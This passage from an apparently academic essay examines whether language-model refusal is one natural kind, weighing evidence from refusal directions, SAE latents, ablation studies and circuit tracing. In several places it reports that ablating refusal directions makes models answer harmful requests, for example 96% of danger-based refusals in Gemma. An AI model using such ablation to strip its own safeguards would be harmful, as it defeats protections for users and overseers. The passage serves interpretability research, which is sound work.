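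| INLP | A stopping rule, which determines the number together with the data; usually the same contrast; probe accuracy, then refusal rates | The leading directions might have had little effect on refusal | A complete set of INLP directions contains the mean difference |
| Learned cones | A dimension that the researcher chooses; target replies to harmful and harmless requests; the probability of those replies, then the rate of harmful answers | The search might have found no effective directions perpendicular to one another | The mean difference produced the targets, and the test requests came from JailbreakBench, as in Arditi and colleagues' work |
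| SAE latents | Dictionary size and a cut-off such as the top ten; refused against answered prompts when selecting latents; firing rates, then refusal rates | Steering with the selected latents might not have raised refusal | Selection uses a difference between averages |

Even SAEs, which seem the most independent because they learn their dictionaries without labels, depend on labels when researchers choose the refusal latents. Arithmetic also partly explains why both SAE latents and INLP directions agree closely with the mean difference.

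Arithmetic explains less of the effects on behaviour, since each intervention could have failed. But most of these studies score replies automatically, by looking for stock phrases or asking another model to judge. If a scoring rule mistakes apologies for refusals, a direction that only makes a model apologise will pass, whichever method found it. The scoring rule is then the shared assumption with probability $q$. Using human readers, or a test that measures something other than the refusal rate, would make the evidence more independent than adding a fifth way of extracting directions.

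Zhao and colleagues used such a test to separate harm from refusal, and Yeo and colleagues also separated them in their SAE study. The finding that harm and refusal are separable therefore rests on two ways of extracting directions and two measures of behaviour. This makes it more robust than the finding that ablating learned vectors leads to harmful answers about as often as ablating the mean difference does.

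### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Shared assumptions are easier to notice if researchers write them down. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose this as a rule for research on the internal workings of neural networks. They use the term "identification assumptions" for the conditions under which a causal claim follows from the results, and argue that "validation is not identification". If ablating a direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction matters in some way, but it may not be the mechanism behind the behaviour. In one study they discuss, intervening on the supposedly correct direction changed behaviour as expected, but so did activating a perpendicular direction in the same subspace.

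Lin and Liu looked for such assumptions in ten papers. None had a section that stated them, and eight at least partly treated a successful test as enough to support the causal claim. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of 30 further papers had a dedicated section, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so this is weak evidence about what the main texts contained.

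Lin and Liu's proposal is sound whatever the audit shows. They ask researchers to say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, give a test or possible counterexample for each core assumption, and explain what would change if an assumption failed. They don't discuss refusal, but the argument from one controlling direction to a claim about kinds needs at least four assumptions.

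One assumption is that the two groups of prompts differ only in whether the model refuses them. The usual contrast set violates this, because its groups also differ in harmfulness. If harmfulness explains the vector, the vector may control refusals without representing refusal. Another assumption is that the edit works through the same mechanism that produces ordinary refusals. Che and Li's edit at a natural value supports this for Gemma 2 2B, though their contrast came from instructions to refuse. If this assumption fails, the researcher has found a way to cause refusals, but the model may never use it on its own.

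The argument also assumes that the score detects refusals and little else, which researchers can check by reading samples of replies. Finally, it assumes that the prompts represent all the reasons for refusing. A set of harmful requests doesn't, so researchers who use one should claim a result about "refusal of dangerous requests" rather than "refusal". The kind claim depends on all four assumptions. The control claim also depends on the score, because a faulty score can't show whether refusals changed, but it could still hold if any of the other three assumptions failed, at least for the prompts the researchers tested.

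### The case for and against one kind

The best evidence that refusal is one kind is that interventions work on prompts unlike those used to derive them. Directions derived from English prompts suppress refusals in most other languages, and adding directions derived from requests that involve no danger makes models refuse dangerous ones. Cheng and colleagues also found that three rather different refusal vectors act through largely the same circuit. The vectors had low cosine similarity, so their similarity can't easily explain the overlap. In Wimsatt's terms, the circuit is robust across vectors but not yet across ways of tracing circuits, since Cheng and colleagues used one procedure for all three vectors. The shared core of SAE latents is weaker evidence because its published size is unreliable.

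Transfer between languages supports a narrower kind than refusal in general, because the translated prompts kept the same reasons for refusing. When the reasons change, the effects carry over less well. In Gemma, ablating Joad and colleagues' filtered mixture turned 96% of refusals in the danger cluster into answers, but only 35% of those based on inability or missing information. The first figure would have been a poor predictor of the second, so by Boyd's standard, refusals of dangerous requests are a better candidate for a kind than refusals in general.

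The angles between directions for different categories are weaker evidence against a common kind. Two methods can return quite different directions from the same activations, as Kazei found, and a low cosine can also come from differences between benchmarks. The separation of harm from refusal doesn't refute the claim of a common kind either, because a single mechanism can have two stages. It counts against the claim only if some refusals skip the harm stage, as refusals to transcribe a recording presumably do.

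Wimsatt also warns against attributing too much to whatever is easiest to detect. Genes and neurons are robust, and he thinks researchers have sometimes credited them with what larger systems do. A refusal direction could likewise be robust, turning up reliably and controlling behaviour, while refusal as developers use the word still depends on much else in the model.

### One decision with several causes

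Both sets of findings might be right. A model could have several ways of detecting a reason to refuse, all of which feed one decision about the output. Let $c_k$ be the strength of reason $k$, such as danger, missing information or lack of ability. The decision signal is

$$D = \sum_k w_k\,c_k,$$

where the weight $w_k$ is how much each reason counts, and the model refuses when $D$ exceeds a threshold.

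This model explains why many directions can cause refusals, since raising any of the reasons raises $D$. It also explains why harmfulness can be separated from refusal, since $c_{\text{danger}}$ and $D$ are different quantities. Removing one reason should stop only the refusals that depend on it, while removing $D$ should stop refusals of every kind.

Gemma's figures of 96% and 35% suggest that the ablated direction does not capture $D$ alone. It may mostly represent danger, or Gemma may have no common decision signal. But the direction could also capture $D$ incompletely. If ablation removes three quarters of the signal, refusals with a weak signal will disappear while those with a strong one survive, and refusals based on inability may have a stronger signal. The middle view therefore fits the data partly because it is flexible, so the fit is not strong support for it.

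A better test would look for $D$ late in the network and use natural values, as Che and Li did. Researchers could record the value of a candidate signal when a model declines to transcribe a recording, then copy it into a dangerous request that the model would otherwise answer. They could also copy values from refused dangerous requests into transcription requests that the model would otherwise answer, and from answered requests into refused ones. If one signal were both sufficient and necessary for both types of refusal, the case for a common decision would be much stronger. The candidate would still need an independent check, such as a second circuit-tracing method and human scoring of the replies.

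If the test succeeded, the decision could count, on Boyd's account, as the mechanism that makes refusals alike. The usefulness of the kind would depend on what else refusals have in common. Knowing the decision might let us predict whether a model answers and how its reply opens, but not the reason it gives. Joad and colleagues could change that reason in Gemma by steering, so it evidently still matters after, or alongside, any decision to refuse. Hacking's resistance concerns human kinds, so it applies more to the category in a developer's policy than to a signal inside a network.

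Craver's argument implies that the same finding could support two classifications. Researchers would count one kind of refusal if they drew the boundary around the decision alone, and several if they included its causes. Neither classification would be wrong about the model, provided that researchers say which boundary they use.

Memory is a well-known case of splitting a category in this way. In *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting*, Craver discusses the argument that memory is not a single kind because memory for skills and memory for facts are separable. He compares it with an argument that the self is an illusion because different parts of the brain realise it separately, and calls the two arguments "deceptively similar". Separable parts evidently don't always justify splitting a category.

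So far, experiments have mainly shown that refusals based on danger can be removed without removing the others, not the reverse. Joad and colleagues removed most of Gemma's refusals based on danger but left many of the others, possibly because the others are harder to remove. An edit that removed refusals based on inability and left those based on danger intact would rule out that explanation. Their results for Llama hint at this pattern, but they lack a reliable baseline.
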